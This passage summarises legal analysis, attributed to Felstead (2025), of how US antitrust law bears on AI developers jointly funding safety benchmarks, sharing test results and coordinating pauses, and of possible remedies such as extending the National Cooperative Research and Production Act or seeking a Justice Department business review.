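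An agreement to build a benchmark together and split the cost would probably fall under antitrust law's rule of reason and have a good chance of surviving a legal challenge. The risk is greater if developers also agree to delay or withhold a model that fails a test, because a court could see this as restricting output. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure but is also one of the hardest antitrust cases.

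Sharing information is another risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists sharing competitively sensitive information among the main legal concerns, along with price fixing and dividing up markets. A developer's estimate for a test could reveal what it pays for staff and computing. Test results for an unreleased model could reveal its capabilities.

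Uncertainty about the law may discourage developers from cooperating even where cooperation is legal. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their exchange to public models for this reason, though commercial secrecy would also explain it.

He discusses several remedies:

- Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already applies the rule of reason to joint research and limits damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for temporary, reviewable pauses linked to a specific danger.
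- Congress could also create an antitrust exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law that covers cybersecurity threats.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and include explicit protection for safety research.
- Developers could ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it gives its view of a specific proposal.

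New guidelines would help the whole industry, and an exemption would give the most certainty, but developers can't create either themselves. They could request a business review now. It would take more work, but a testing pool could submit an unusually concrete proposal stating the formula for shares, who sees the cost figures, and whether a failed test affects a model's release.
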